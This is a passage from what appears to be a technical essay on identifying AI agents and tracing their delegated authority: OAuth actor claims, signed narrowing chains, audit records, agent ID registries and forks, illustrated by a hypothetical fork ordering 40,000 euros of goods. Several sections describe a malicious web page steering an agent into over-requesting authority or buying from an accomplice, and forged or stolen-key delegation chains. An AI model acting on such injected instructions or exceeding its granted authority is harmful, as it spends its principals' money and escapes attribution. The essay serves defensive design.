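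In March, Lombardo, the Amazon Web Services engineer who co-wrote the WIMSE draft on agents, argued that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for each authorisation server, because the agents that a task will involve cannot all be known in advance. Lombardo wanted more guidance in the standard's security section but doubted that more mandatory rules would help. Chhaya had cited a vulnerability in Microsoft's identity service as a precedent. Lombardo disputed the comparison because that vulnerability was caused by an unsigned token and a missing check on which customer the token belonged to. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than the original report had suggested.

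They still disagreed on the main point. Chhaya replied that a server's risk assessment can't cover a risk nobody has described, and asked that the specifications at least name the attack. Both thought the work belonged in a separate draft, not in RFC 8693. Lombardo agreed that a standard chain of actors "needs to happen", but noted that an audit trail also discloses past interactions to everyone who receives it.

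Companies can act without waiting for a new standard. Chhaya advises them to keep their own record of each delegation on a server, compare incoming chains with it, and be suspicious if permissions grow from one step to the next. Such a record would help Alice's company even without an attack. If the authorisation server logged both inputs to every exchange, an investigator could check whether 7a's token was derived from the one issued to 7.

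### Which party goes in which claim

Two companies can both use OAuth correctly and still describe the same order differently. Jones and colleagues say only what the two input tokens "typically" represent, and they leave most questions about token contents to other documents. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that developers routinely use `sub` for users, service accounts, AI agents and other workloads, with no standard way to mark which kind `sub` identifies. Many systems also omit `act` and infer the actor from the client identifier.

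| Practice | `sub` | `act` | What the supplier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as its own subject | 7a | None | 7a placed the order, for reasons unknown |
| Actor inferred from the client | Alice | None | Someone or something used the restocking software with Alice's permissions |
| Delegation | Alice | 7a | 7a placed the order on Alice's behalf |

A supplier can learn whether a single customer puts the human or the agent in `sub`, but with many customers it may misread some of the tokens. These errors matter most in a dispute. If the supplier expects a human in `sub` and finds an agent, it may look for an employee called restock-07. If it expects an agent and finds Alice, it may wrongly conclude that she placed the order herself.

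### What a client identifier identifies

The second row of the table depends on what `client_id` refers to. OAuth's designers had apps in mind, and an app that a million people install may have one identifier or a million. Lombardo said that the working group discussed at IETF 124 in November 2025 whether the identifier refers to a "functional client" that can run many times or to one technical instance of that client, and did not treat the question as settled.

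The choice made little difference for a calendar app, where the service could usually tell from the user's name in the token whose calendar to open. It matters more when one user has 21 copies of an agent. *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, a post on McGuinness's blog, describes fleets in which a single client runs as many short-lived processes, often on the customer's own machines. Some of these processes start sub-agents with narrower authority. If a process's token identifies the acting party only by `client_id = planner-agent`, an investigator cannot find out which copy acted, with what key or on whose authority.

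The WIMSE group's draft on agents lets an agent use its workload identifier as its OAuth client identifier, so any vagueness in the workload identifier carries over to the client identifier. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) describes a newer way of naming clients, but it doesn't remove this vagueness. The client identifier is a web address, and the authorisation server fetches a document from that address to learn about the client. Clients then don't have to be registered beforehand, which helps when an agent uses a service for the first time. But 7 and 7a could both give the same address, and the server would fetch the same description for each.

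The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session in November 2026 at IETF 127 in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the groups examined the assumptions behind client identifiers, but mentions no decision. Flanagan adds that people in the field have not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one instance of it. Flanagan's example is an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task, which raises the question of what a service needs to know about that sub-agent.

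Flanagan doubts that every service needs to know exactly who is acting for whom. A supplier can check that an agent has authority to order goods without learning who gave it that authority, and knowing which software is calling isn't enough to decide whether to allow the call. More detailed identifiers also put the privacy of the people behind the agents at risk. If several services see the same identifiers, they could combine their records and work out what someone was trying to do, and perhaps under what constraints. Giving Alice's supplier the name of a purchasing manager is probably harmless, but the same chain on a request to a clinic or a recruitment site could reveal a good deal.

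### What the OAuth Actor Profile would fix

In April 2026, McGuinness proposed fixed meanings for the claims. `client_id` would identify the registered client, `sub` the party whose authority is in use, and the outermost `act.sub` the party making the request. Services would base their decisions on the combination of Alice and 7a. If a token did not name an actor, a service could not assume that the client was the actor, which would rule out the guess in the second row of the table.

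The proposal adds a claim, `sub_profile`, that marks what kind of entity an identifier belongs to, so the supplier could tell an AI agent from an employee without guessing from the name. Each actor's identifier would also come with its issuer's identifier, because two companies may both have an agent called restock-07. A service must treat two identifiers as different parties unless it has a configured rule for matching them. Without such a rule, the supplier could not merge 7 and 7a in its records just because their names begin the same way.

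Authorisation servers and services could also announce that they support the profile, so that two companies would not need to agree on the format beforehand. The same structure would apply to several types of token. In McGuinness's example, a request to book a business trip passes from an employer's systems to a booking company's and then to an internal tool. Each organisation issues its own token, but the traveller stays in `sub`, and the actor changes only when a new party explicitly takes over.

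The profile lets each organisation decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular person. Dissanayaka wanted the server to check this at every step, but a clearer format does not ensure that it will. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), would add a signed receipt for each step, so that a recipient need not rely only on the last server for evidence of the earlier steps.

Fixing the meanings of the claims also doesn't ensure that 7a has its own name. Two further drafts by McGuinness address this. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) keeps one `client_id` for the software and has each running copy identify itself with a signed actor token. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) applies the idea to platforms that run many agents at once and adds rules for agents that start sub-agents. An agent attester would attest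 to the instance's identifier and to the platform, model and runtime environment behind it.

The attester's statement would identify the model for Alice's supplier, which the delegation token above does not. How far the supplier could rely on it would depend on who runs the attester. If Alice's company runs it, the supplier would have a signed statement from its opponent in the dispute, which is better than an unsigned log but is not independent evidence. The attester, like SPIRE, would also depend on the company's software to report that 7a exists.

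## Signed delegation chains

The list of actors in an OAuth token carries only the authorisation server's signature, and even an honest server can sign a false history. A signed delegation chain is harder to forge because each party that passes on authority signs a record of doing so, which includes a hash of the previous record. Each party may pass on all or part of the authority it received, but no more.

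Companies already try to stop authority from growing. But according to the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), the limit often exists only in the issuer's own policy, so a company that receives the token can't check it.

### The narrowing rule

Let A(0) be the set of acts that the first agent may perform, A(1) the set that it passes to the next agent, and so on up to A(n) for the agent that finally acts. The rule is:

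```
A(i) ⊆ A(i−1)    for every i from 1 to n
```

A service may accept an act only if the act is in A(n). Because the sets never grow, any act in A(n) is also in A(0), so the service does not have to ask the earlier agents whether they would have allowed it.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes checks that a program can run to ensure that no agent delegates more authority than it has. Each agent gets a token that lists its permitted actions, their targets and limits such as a maximum value. When an agent requests authority from its parent, it receives only the part of the request that the parent's own authority covers. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into asking for more, the agent therefore gets nothing its parent lacked. The child's token must include every limit in the parent's, at least as strict, because a missing limit would mean no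 limit. The child's token may not expire later than the parent's, and a service must refuse any action that falls under a type of limit it doesn't recognise.

Each token after the first also contains a hash of the exact text that its parent's signature covers. If someone swaps in a parent that grants broader permissions, the hash no longer matches. The agent presents the whole chain, and the service checks the signatures, hashes, chain length and expiry times, and that permissions only narrow along the chain. It then checks that the agent has the private key that the last token is bound to, that no token is on a stored revocation list, and finally that the last token permits the requested act. The service can do all this without calling the authorisation server.

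### Where the 40,000-euro order fails

Suppose Alice's company limits the orchestrator to 20,000 euros per order, and the orchestrator limits sub-agent 7 to 5,000. The fork 7a gets a token of its own with the same limit as 7:

```
A(0)  orchestrator   orders up to 20,000 euros   expires 12:00
A(1)  sub-agent 7    orders up to  5,000 euros   expires 11:00
A(2)  fork 7a        orders up to  5,000 euros   expires 10:05
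```

If 7a now tries to order goods for 40,000 euros, the first four chains below all fail, but at different checks.

| What 7a presents | Result at the supplier |
|---|---|
| The chain above | Refused at the last check, because the order is not in A(2) |
| A token for 7a with a limit of 50,000 | Refused when the supplier compares A(2) with A(1) |
| A token for 7a with no limit | Refused at the same comparison |
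| 7's token, edited to allow 50,000 | Refused because the signature on 7's token is wrong |
| A chain in which no token ever had a limit | Accepted |

The last row describes the token in the previous section, which permitted `orders:create` without further restriction. Every set in that chain includes orders of any size, so each is a subset of the one before and the rule rejects none of them. Signed narrowing can enforce a limit only if someone at the company sets one.

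A limit per order also doesn't limit the total. With the tokens above, 7a could place eight valid orders of 5,000 euros each. The rule checks each child against its parent but not against its siblings, so the orchestrator could give all 20 sub-agents a limit of 5,000 and expose the company to 100,000 euros in a single round of orders. Asor acknowledges that the token format doesn't restrict how many children a parent may have, and leaves this to whoever issues the tokens. To limit the total, somebody would have to keep a running count.

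Chain length is easier to control. The first token sets a maximum, and Asor suggests a low one, such as five. If Alice's company set the maximum to two, the supplier would accept tokens for the orchestrator and its 20 sub-agents but refuse a token for any fork of a sub-agent.

### Four proposed formats

Asor's draft is one of at least four proposals from 2026 for recording delegation in OAuth tokens. They differ mainly in who signs each step and whether a server has to take part in it.

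*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six "profiles", or sets of rules, by combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the declared profiles, the authorisation server vouches for the chain. In the verified profiles, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a value computed from all the proofs so far. An agent joins the chain only when it uses its authority to contact another party, not when it receives a token. A recipient can also sign an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a step.

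The `delegation_chain` claim from Liu and colleagues is a list of records that accompanies the `act` claim. Each record identifies the agent that delegated and the agent that received authority, and includes the time and the server's signature. It can also include the permissions or a detailed policy, a short description of the task, and a reference to the user's original consent. The task description and consent reference come closest to recording what Alice asked for. Liu and colleagues recommend but don't require that the delegating agent sign too, so that a compromised server could not forge a delegation on its own.

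In McGuinness (2026), *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, the server that adds a new actor to the token signs a receipt for that step. This is useful when a task crosses several companies, because the final recipient can check each company's signature on the step it handled. Receipts would add little to Alice's order, because the server that issued all three tokens would also sign all three receipts, and the supplier already had to trust that server. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* also excludes proof of what permissions an earlier token contained, so receipts can't show that permissions narrowed from one token to the next.

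| Proposal | What it records for each step | Who signs | Does a server take part in each step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six actor-chain profiles | The acting agent, as far as the profile discloses it, and an identifier for the whole task | The server, and in verified profiles also the agent | Yes |
| `delegation_chain` | Both parties and the time, with optional permissions, policy and purpose | The server, and preferably also the delegating agent | Yes |
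| Actor receipts | The new actor, the user and optionally the key in use | The server that added the actor | Yes |
| Agent Delegation Chain (Asor) | The authority granted, its expiry and the position in the chain | A trusted root for the first token; the signer of later tokens is unspecified | Not for verification |

The last row has a gap because Asor requires a valid signature on every token but specifies the key only for the first. Anyone who has seen 7's token can compute its hash, so the hash doesn't show that 7 approved the fork. The obvious fix would be to require 7 to sign 7a's token with the key that 7's own token is bound to. A supplier could then conclude that 7, or someone with its key, had approved the fork.

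Involving a server in each step has the drawbacks that Chhaya pointed out, but it lets the server refuse a step. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the server can also stop and ask the user first, for example when an agent delegates to another for the first time. Offline checking avoids those drawbacks, but a supplier may accept a token that the company revoked after the supplier last fetched the list. Asor therefore recommends that tokens for the agents at the end of a chain last only seconds or minutes.

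All four are individual drafts that no working group has adopted. As Flanagan points out, discussion in the OAuth group doesn't mean the group has accepted a proposal. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. The April version of the receipts draft expired on 29 October 2026. `delegation_chain` expires on 8 December and the six profiles on 17 December. Asor's draft expires on 28 February 2027, and Asor hopes to merge its approach with two similar drafts. A company that builds on any of these formats now should expect to change its software later.

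### The AUDIT session at IETF 127

A delegation chain inside a token helps an investigator only if someone stores it and can connect it to what the agents did. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes a common layer of audit records for this purpose. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct the path from a user's intent to the final action, even if the delegation chain changed along the way. The paper is the technical basis for AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), a proposed IETF working group.

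New IETF groups often start with a "Birds of a Feather" session, an initial discussion of a topic. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) first requested one in May. The IETF declined on 6 July, but the session took place at IETF 127 in November. The agenda allotted 15 minutes to use cases, including cloud services that companies set up through agents, and 30 minutes to open discussion of the group's scope and charter.

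The session could not have chosen among the four formats, because its rules excluded presentations of solution drafts. It is unclear whether the session led to a new group. The agenda ended with questions to the participants and next steps. Flanagan mentions the session in a 1 December account of the meeting but reports no decision.

### Who released the output, and who agreed to the delegation

Suppose the orchestrator runs at Alice's company but sub-agent 7 runs at an outside purchasing firm. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) identifies two gaps in the evidence that ordinary credentials would provide after a bad order. A credential may show that sub-agent 7 had permission to order, but it doesn't show that the firm's systems released this order. Also, someone who steals the firm's signing key can sign a record that names Alice's orchestrator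 as the parent, even though the orchestrator never agreed.

The proposed fix for the first gap is for the operator's software to hash each output as it leaves and sign a record containing the hash. The record also identifies the instance, its parent and its position in the chain. The agent cannot access the signing key or fill in the record's fields. If someone alters the output in transit, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

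For the second gap, they compare three ways of linking the records:

- In a signed linked list, each record contains a hash of its parent, and the child's operator signs it.
- In a Merkle chain, each record contains a single hash computed from all the records so far. This can make it possible to prove that one ancestor belongs to the chain without presenting all the others, but the child's operator is still the only signer.
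- In a co-signed graph, the operators of parent and child both sign any link that crosses from one to the other. Their signatures cover the parent's record and every field of the child's.

A thief who steals the purchasing firm's key can attach a false record to any parent in the first two designs, because a parent's hash is easy to compute and the parent's signature isn't required. The co-signed graph rejects the record because the thief lacks the signature of Alice's company. Liu and Yu prove this by showing that a successful attack would require forging a signature or breaking the hash function. All three designs fail if the thief has both companies' keys, or if a company rewrites the part of the chain within its own systems, where even the co-signed graph requires only that company's signature.

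That last weakness applies to the original version of Alice's order, in which the orchestrator, 7 and 7a all run at her company. The supplier would have a signed chain, but the company could have rewritten every step before presenting it.

To test whether the software enforced these rules, Liu and Yu generated false chains by adding a record with no real parent, cutting one out of the middle, moving one to another chain, changing an ancestor after it had children, or adding more children than a parent's signed limit allowed. They ran each of these five attacks 1,000 times against each design, then repeated the first four with the full set of checks, which included signatures and output hashes, for 27,000 trials in all. The software accepted none of the false chains. Because the attacks came from a fixed list, this is evidence that the program follows its specification, but little evidence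 of how it would handle other attacks. Catching extra children also required the checking software to keep a count, which a supplier looking at one chain at a time would not have.

The measured costs were small:

| Measurement | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the links at a depth of five | 0.024 ms | 0.073 ms | 0.499 ms |
| Complete task with a local language model (770.8 ms without any evidence) | 826.2 ms | Not measured | 813.1 ms |
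| Evidence attached to the task | 1,868 bytes | Not measured | 2,096 bytes |

In the complete task, one agent found another, which called a tool and then produced text with a small Llama model. The co-signed version took 5.5% longer than the version with no evidence. It was also faster than the linked list, even though the linked list has less to sign and check, so with only 30 tasks per condition, much of the difference is probably due to chance. In a separate test on three Amazon cloud servers in different zones, creating the evidence took 3.7 ms on average and checking it took 5.0 ms. Those figures leave out encrypted connections and any key-management service, both of which a company would probably use. Even so, the delay would be minor for an agent that waits hundreds of milliseconds for each reply from its model.

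Availability is probably the bigger problem. The parent's operator has to be online to co-sign, and if it refuses or takes too long, the delegation fails. Alice's company might accept this for large orders but find it annoying for a two-minute price check.

### Misled agents, bad purchases and copied keys

A valid chain can still end in a harmful act. If a malicious web page causes 7a to order 4,900 euros' worth of goods from an accomplice's listing, the order is within the limit and all the signatures are correct. Liu and Yu acknowledge that their system records outputs steered by an attacker but is not designed to prevent them. Narrowing still reduces the possible loss from 40,000 euros to 5,000 per order.

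A chain also can't show that an act was sensible. Even if nobody deceives it, 7a could buy 4,900 euros' worth of shelving that the warehouse doesn't need. The company could add more limits, such as a list of permitted products, but a rule that specified exactly what the warehouse needed would leave little for the agent to decide.

Copied keys are the hardest problem for attribution. If 7a, a fork of agent 7, starts with a copy of 7's key, it can use 7's token, and the chain will end at 7 with no sign that 7a exists. The limit on chain length won't help, because 7a adds no step to the chain.

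Keeping the key outside the agent, as Liu and Yu do, prevents the fork from copying it. But then the operator's software signs for all the agents and distinguishes 7 from 7a by the instance identifier it writes into the record. Their format has a `branch` label that could mark a fork, but they did not fully test whether such labels match what happened. Unless the copies run in isolation with separate keys, the supplier still relies on Alice's company to label them honestly, although the company has now signed its account and can't easily change it after handing it over.

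### How much of the chain to disclose

To check offline that each token narrows the one before, the supplier has to see all of them, including the one that lets the orchestrator spend up to 20,000 euros per order. The supplier would learn how the company divides its purchasing among agents and how much it is prepared to spend, which would weaken Alice's position in her next price negotiation.

The limits a person sets for an agent can reveal private information. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs very little of this information, but a chain that recorded the purpose and policy of each step could disclose all of it. Repeated keys can also link a person's requests, as repeated identifiers can. McGuinness therefore advises issuers to leave earlier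 keys out of receipts unless they have assessed this risk for the services that will receive them.

The profiles by Prasad and colleagues offer three levels of disclosure. Full disclosure shows every agent in the chain, as in their example of an emergency change to critical infrastructure. Subset disclosure lets the authorisation server choose which agents each recipient may see, as in a regulated review of a merger. They suggest actor-only disclosure, which shows just the current agent, for processing bank transfers.

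Hiding earlier agents limits what a recipient can decide. A supplier that had blocked agent 7 could refuse 7a under full disclosure, because 7 appears in 7a's chain. Plain token exchange does not allow a refusal on that basis. With actor-only disclosure, the supplier would see only 7a and have no reason to object.

The verified profiles reduce this conflict for investigations, though not for decisions made at the time. The supplier's token would show only 7a, but it would also contain the value computed from the signed proofs of every step. In a dispute, the company could show the proofs to an auditor, who could check them against that value and would see a mismatch if the company had substituted a different history. If the company had lost or deleted the proofs, the supplier would have evidence that a longer chain existed but could not learn who was in it.

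## Proposals for agent IDs

A delegation chain covers a single task. It can show Alice's supplier how 7a got permission to order, but not whether 7a caused trouble at another supplier yesterday or whom to call to have it stopped. An agent ID, which the agent presents to the parties it deals with, could fill this gap by linking to information about the agent and to someone responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in detail.

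### One ID per instance

One proposal compares an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number. A Boeing 747's tail number identifies that one aircraft, and an inspector can use it to look up the aircraft's incidents and repairs, as well as facts about all 747s. A model name is more like "747", because it applies equally to agent 7, agent 7a and copies at other companies.

Chan and colleagues assign IDs to individual instances because two instances of one model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. They define an instance as a context window plus the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. User accounts and API tokens are too coarse to tell instances apart, and a token can't identify an agent across different services.

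The ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier has a part that all instances of a system share and a part that is unique to the instance. Attributes can cover past incidents, test results, the instructions in the context, and links to other instances. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest only a system card (the developer's description of the system and its risks), a database of incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

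The links matter most when agents start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fraudster's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, and each sub-agent makes scam calls. The telephone company logs each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could probably have traced the calls through network addresses, so here the IDs would mostly save time.

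### Who would issue IDs, and why anyone would use one

Chan and colleagues expect the companies that run AI systems for users to issue the IDs, because they can see when a user opens a new chat. However, some new agents are invisible to these companies. A user can feed the replies of two hosted instances into a program at home, and neither host will know that a combined agent exists. Similarly, if Alice's company calls a hosted model for restocking, only the company's own software can identify which requests come from 7a, so the company would have to issue that ID itself.

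Holders of an ID must put in some effort and give up some privacy, while much of the benefit goes to others, so the pressure to adopt IDs would have to come from those others. Governments could require IDs for large payments, services could set lower rate limits for agents without one, and large companies could refuse to deal with such agents. The precedent is HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. It became normal without a central enforcer because browsers warned users about sites that lacked certificates and a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, automated the process of getting one. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access.

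By the end of 2025, few agents offered even a name that others could check. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents:

| What the developer documented by 31 December 2025 | Agents |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 of 30 |
| A stable name for web requests and the network addresses they come from | 7 of 30 |
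| A cryptographic signature on requests | 1 of 30 (ChatGPT Agent) |

These figures come from public documents and letters to developers, not from tests of the agents. Some of the 21 may disclose what they are without documenting it, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Thirteen of the 30 are tools for automating work inside companies, which may have less need to identify themselves to outsiders. Even the best entry doesn't provide an ID for each instance. A signature from ChatGPT Agent shows which product sent a request, but doesn't by itself show which instance sent it or for whom.

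Websites currently give agents a reason not to identify themselves. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with a program that differed from an ordinary browser only in the name it sent. When that name was ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused the program and another 5% served an altered page. Refusals ranged from 18% to 28% across the AI names tested, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot and 0.5% for Firefox. Most of the refusals did not appear in any policy the site had published.

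Sites served many more pages to an agent that could prove its name. Chen and colleagues also requested a sample of pages through Anthropic's own fetcher, which sites can recognise by its published network addresses. The fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to serve to the researchers' imitation of it. An honest agent that can't prove its name therefore does worse than one that pretends to be a browser. This supports the plan to reward IDs, but only if agents can prove them before services start asking for names.

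Some sites may turn away even a verified agent. Flanagan points out that an agent threatens some business models if it compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs without anyone seeing an advertisement or an upgrade offer.

### What a fork does to an ID

When an agent copies itself, the ID issuer can let the copy keep the original's ID or give it a new ID that points to the original. If it gives a new ID, the issuer can also require new authorisation before the copy may act.

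Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved instance keep its ID when a user reloads it, because its earlier incidents still help to explain its behaviour. This makes sense when an agent merely resumes, since under an SVID that names only the running process, the resumed agent looks like a new one. But if 7 and 7a run at the same time, a shared ID does not distinguish them any better than a shared SVID would.

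Chan and colleagues propose giving branches that continue separately their own IDs, each linked to the common ancestor. The supplier can use the link to learn about 7a's history, but not to find out whether anyone allowed 7a to spend money.

Several papers from 2026 separate an agent's content from its identity and authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) gives each new generation of an agent exactly one parent from which it can derive authority. Two generations with identical content still have different identities. A record may also state where copied code or a saved state came from, but that source confers no authority. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), two copies may have the same memories and answer questions about their identity in the same way, but only the authorised successor may continue as the agent. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving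 Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) gives a cloned or forked agent a new identity and new keys, and by default none of its parent's credentials or permissions.

The last approach seems best for an agent that can spend money, but it adds a request before each fork can start work. It also fails if 7a copies 7's key along with the rest of 7's state.

Under this approach, the company might hold these records for the two agents, using the spending limits from the earlier example:

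```
Sub-agent 7
  identifier    restock-v3:52b1
  issuer        Alice's company
  responsible   Alice's company, purchasing department
  parent        orchestrator:1f08, which started it as a sub-agent
  children      restock-v3:c9e4 (fork)
  authority     orders up to 5,000 euros, until 11:00
  system card   restock-v3
  incidents     none of its own; see c9e4

Fork 7a
  identifier    restock-v3:c9e4
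  issuer        Alice's company
  responsible   Alice's company, purchasing department
  parent        restock-v3:52b1, which it copied after step 31
  children      none
  authority     orders up to 5,000 euros, until 10:05; new grant
  system card   restock-v3
  incidents     tried to place an order for 40,000 euros
```

After the attempted order, the step number in 7a's record would help the company decide which agents to stop. If a malicious web page caused the order and 7 had read that page at step 20, both agents have the page in their context, and the company should stop both. If 7a read the page at step 35, 7 is probably unaffected. Chan and colleagues note that an incident in one branch can be relevant to another, but leave open how widely such information should be shared.

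A user can avoid the link to a parent by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The host could check for this by looking for similar inputs from the same user, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

When two agents merge, the resulting agent has two histories and might claim both sets of permissions. Chan and colleagues give it a new ID with links to both originals, which may keep running. *Personal Singularity* also allows an agent to have several parents and gives it a new identity. But *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* has no rule for merging and doesn't allow an agent to get authority from a second parent.

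Suppose one of Alice's agents may place orders and another may approve invoices. If a merged agent inherited both permissions, it could approve payment for its own purchases, which the company presumably divided the work to prevent. Under the restriction, the merged agent would have only one source of authority, so it could retain the information both agents had but would have to request any further permissions.

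### A different identifier for each service

An ID that stays the same everywhere lets services combine their information about its owner. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe in AI Frontiers a design meant to prevent this. The design came out of an August workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere.

Under this design, Alice's company would register each agent with a third-party registry and list itself as the legal person responsible for the agent. The agent would then use pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, meaning a different pseudonym for each party it deals with. The supplier might see `p-83f1` while a rival supplier sees `p-20c7`, and neither string reveals the company's name. Someone with a complaint can ask the registry to trace the identifier to the company, as with a licence plate.

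Each service would decide whether to ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that its identifier exists, or query parts of its profile at the registry. The profile would list the models behind the agent and the tests they have undergone, the principal, the agent's permissions and who approved them, and perhaps its purpose. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through due process after the agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues compare these levels of checking to the way people show ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash.

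The supplier would have a party to pursue without learning about Alice in advance. But the two suppliers could no longer discover by themselves that the same agent had cheated them both. Only the registry could connect the complaints, so it would have to collect incident reports as well as names. The pseudonym also protects Alice less when the agent buys physical goods, because the supplier needs a delivery address.

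Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to record the genealogy of forked, cloned and merged agents, including agents that exist for only 20 milliseconds. They don't describe how a fork would register. If a fork's ID showed its parent, two services that saw the same parent could match the pseudonyms. The registry could keep the genealogy private, but it would then depend on the operator to report each fork.

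### Binding the ID to code, an owner or a credential

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose an ID meant to prove who is operating the agent and which program is running, neither of which a key can prove. They compute the ID from a fingerprint of the program, a hash of its configuration, the user's identifier and a name. The user registers it on a blockchain after an identity check that doesn't have to make their real name public.

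When the agent runs, a camera compares the operator's face with a stored template. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the face matched, that the configuration is the registered one, and that the registered program carried out each step. Such a proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the configuration 31 seconds, and each later step 38 to 40 seconds. A three-step task therefore needs about 163 seconds of proving, which is longer than some sub-agents exist. Checking a proof takes less than a tenth of a second.

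This ID has no field for the instance, so 7 and 7a would share it. Each step's proof builds on the previous one, so after the fork two different proofs would extend the same earlier proof. Anyone who held both could see the split, but the supplier would normally hold only 7a's. The proof can also show that a reply came from a particular model provider and that the agent's program processed it correctly, but not that the reply made sense given what the agent had read.

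*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) ties each agent's ID to its owner. AGTP (Agent Transfer Protocol) is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. Its Agent-ID is a hash of a signed "genesis" document that names the agent's owner. Every request must include both the Agent-ID and an Owner-ID, and a service must refuse a request without an Owner-ID. Whenever an agent answers a request, it signs a record that contains the hash of its previous record. If the action continues another agent's work, the record also points to that agent's relevant record, so an auditor can follow the links from one agent to the next.

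The draft has no explicit rule for forks. A fork with its own genesis document would have its own ID. If 7a instead kept 7's document and key, both would sign as 7, and their next records would point to the same previous record. The June version of the draft had an expiry date of 3 December 2026.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agreement on research priorities in AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes a principle called "traceable identity". Under this principle, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier, and its credentials should be limited in scope and time and not transferable. The purpose is to let others verify an agent, attribute its actions and intervene when it malfunctions.

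The principle doesn't prescribe an ID format, but it assigns a role to each party. Model developers should report where a model comes from and when fine-tuning or an upgrade changes it, so that operators can have the agent's credentials checked again. Agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, operators manage the credentials, and cloud platforms tie them to a particular running environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. The companion report notes that operators may create, clone and delete agents too quickly for lasting credentials, and suggests temporary ones. It doesn't settle whether a clone is a new agent.

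| Proposal | What the ID identifies | Who can find the responsible party | What fork 7a gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One instance | Depends on the attributes and who may see them | A new ID with a link to 7's |
| Hadfield and colleagues | A registered agent, under a different name for each service | The registry, and others if it discloses the name | Not specified |
| Lin and colleagues | A program and configuration tied to a user | Anyone can look up the user's identifier, but not necessarily a real name | The same ID as 7 |
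| Hood | An agent with its own genesis document | Any service that receives a request, unless the owner has a pseudonym | Not specified |
| Singapore principle | An agent, in a format left to others | Not specified | Not specified |

### Tracking the people behind agents

The times and details of an agent's actions can reveal whose agent it is, even if its ID alone reveals nothing. Chan and colleagues add that a database linking IDs to user accounts could leak, or a government could force the company that keeps it to hand over names. Advertisers could also recognise a long-lived agent and try to influence what it buys for its user. The privacy risk is especially clear with AGTP, which ties everything an agent does to one owner.

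Hood offers two remedies. The platform that issues the IDs can replace a person's name with a pseudonym and store the real name separately, or an owner can use several Agent-IDs under separate Owner-IDs. The second remedy protects privacy better but also lets a repeat offender look like several newcomers. Pairwise identifiers avoid this problem if the registry records which ones belong to the same owner, but it then holds a great deal of information.

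A narrower ID requirement would reduce the risk more simply. The consequences of an agent's act seem a better test of when to require an ID than the kind of owner it has. A shop doesn't need an ID from an agent that only reads a price list. A company has less claim to privacy for its purchasing agents than a patient has for an agent that books medical appointments, but exempting all personal agents would go too far, because a fraudster could describe any agent as personal.

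### Who may run an agent

Whoever issues IDs can also refuse them. If important services required an ID, people who run their own agents could lose access or have to move to a large provider. Chan and colleagues foresee networks in which agents with IDs deal mainly with each other, leaving everyone else at a disadvantage. With a state register, an issuer's refusal would also have legal force.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) objects to central issuers on practical grounds too, because platforms that distrust each other have no common registrar, and agents fork and disappear at machine speed. The paper proposes that each agent create its own identifier from a cryptographic key, without anyone's permission, and attach a signed delegation from a human.

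Self-made identifiers are free to create, and Ramil and colleagues themselves assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models very cheaply. One person could therefore present a thousand agents as unrelated. The human's signature makes someone answerable, but an issuer still has to verify that human. Having several issuers compete under public rules would limit the power of any one of them, much as website owners can choose who certifies their site.

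### Open-weight models and agents without IDs

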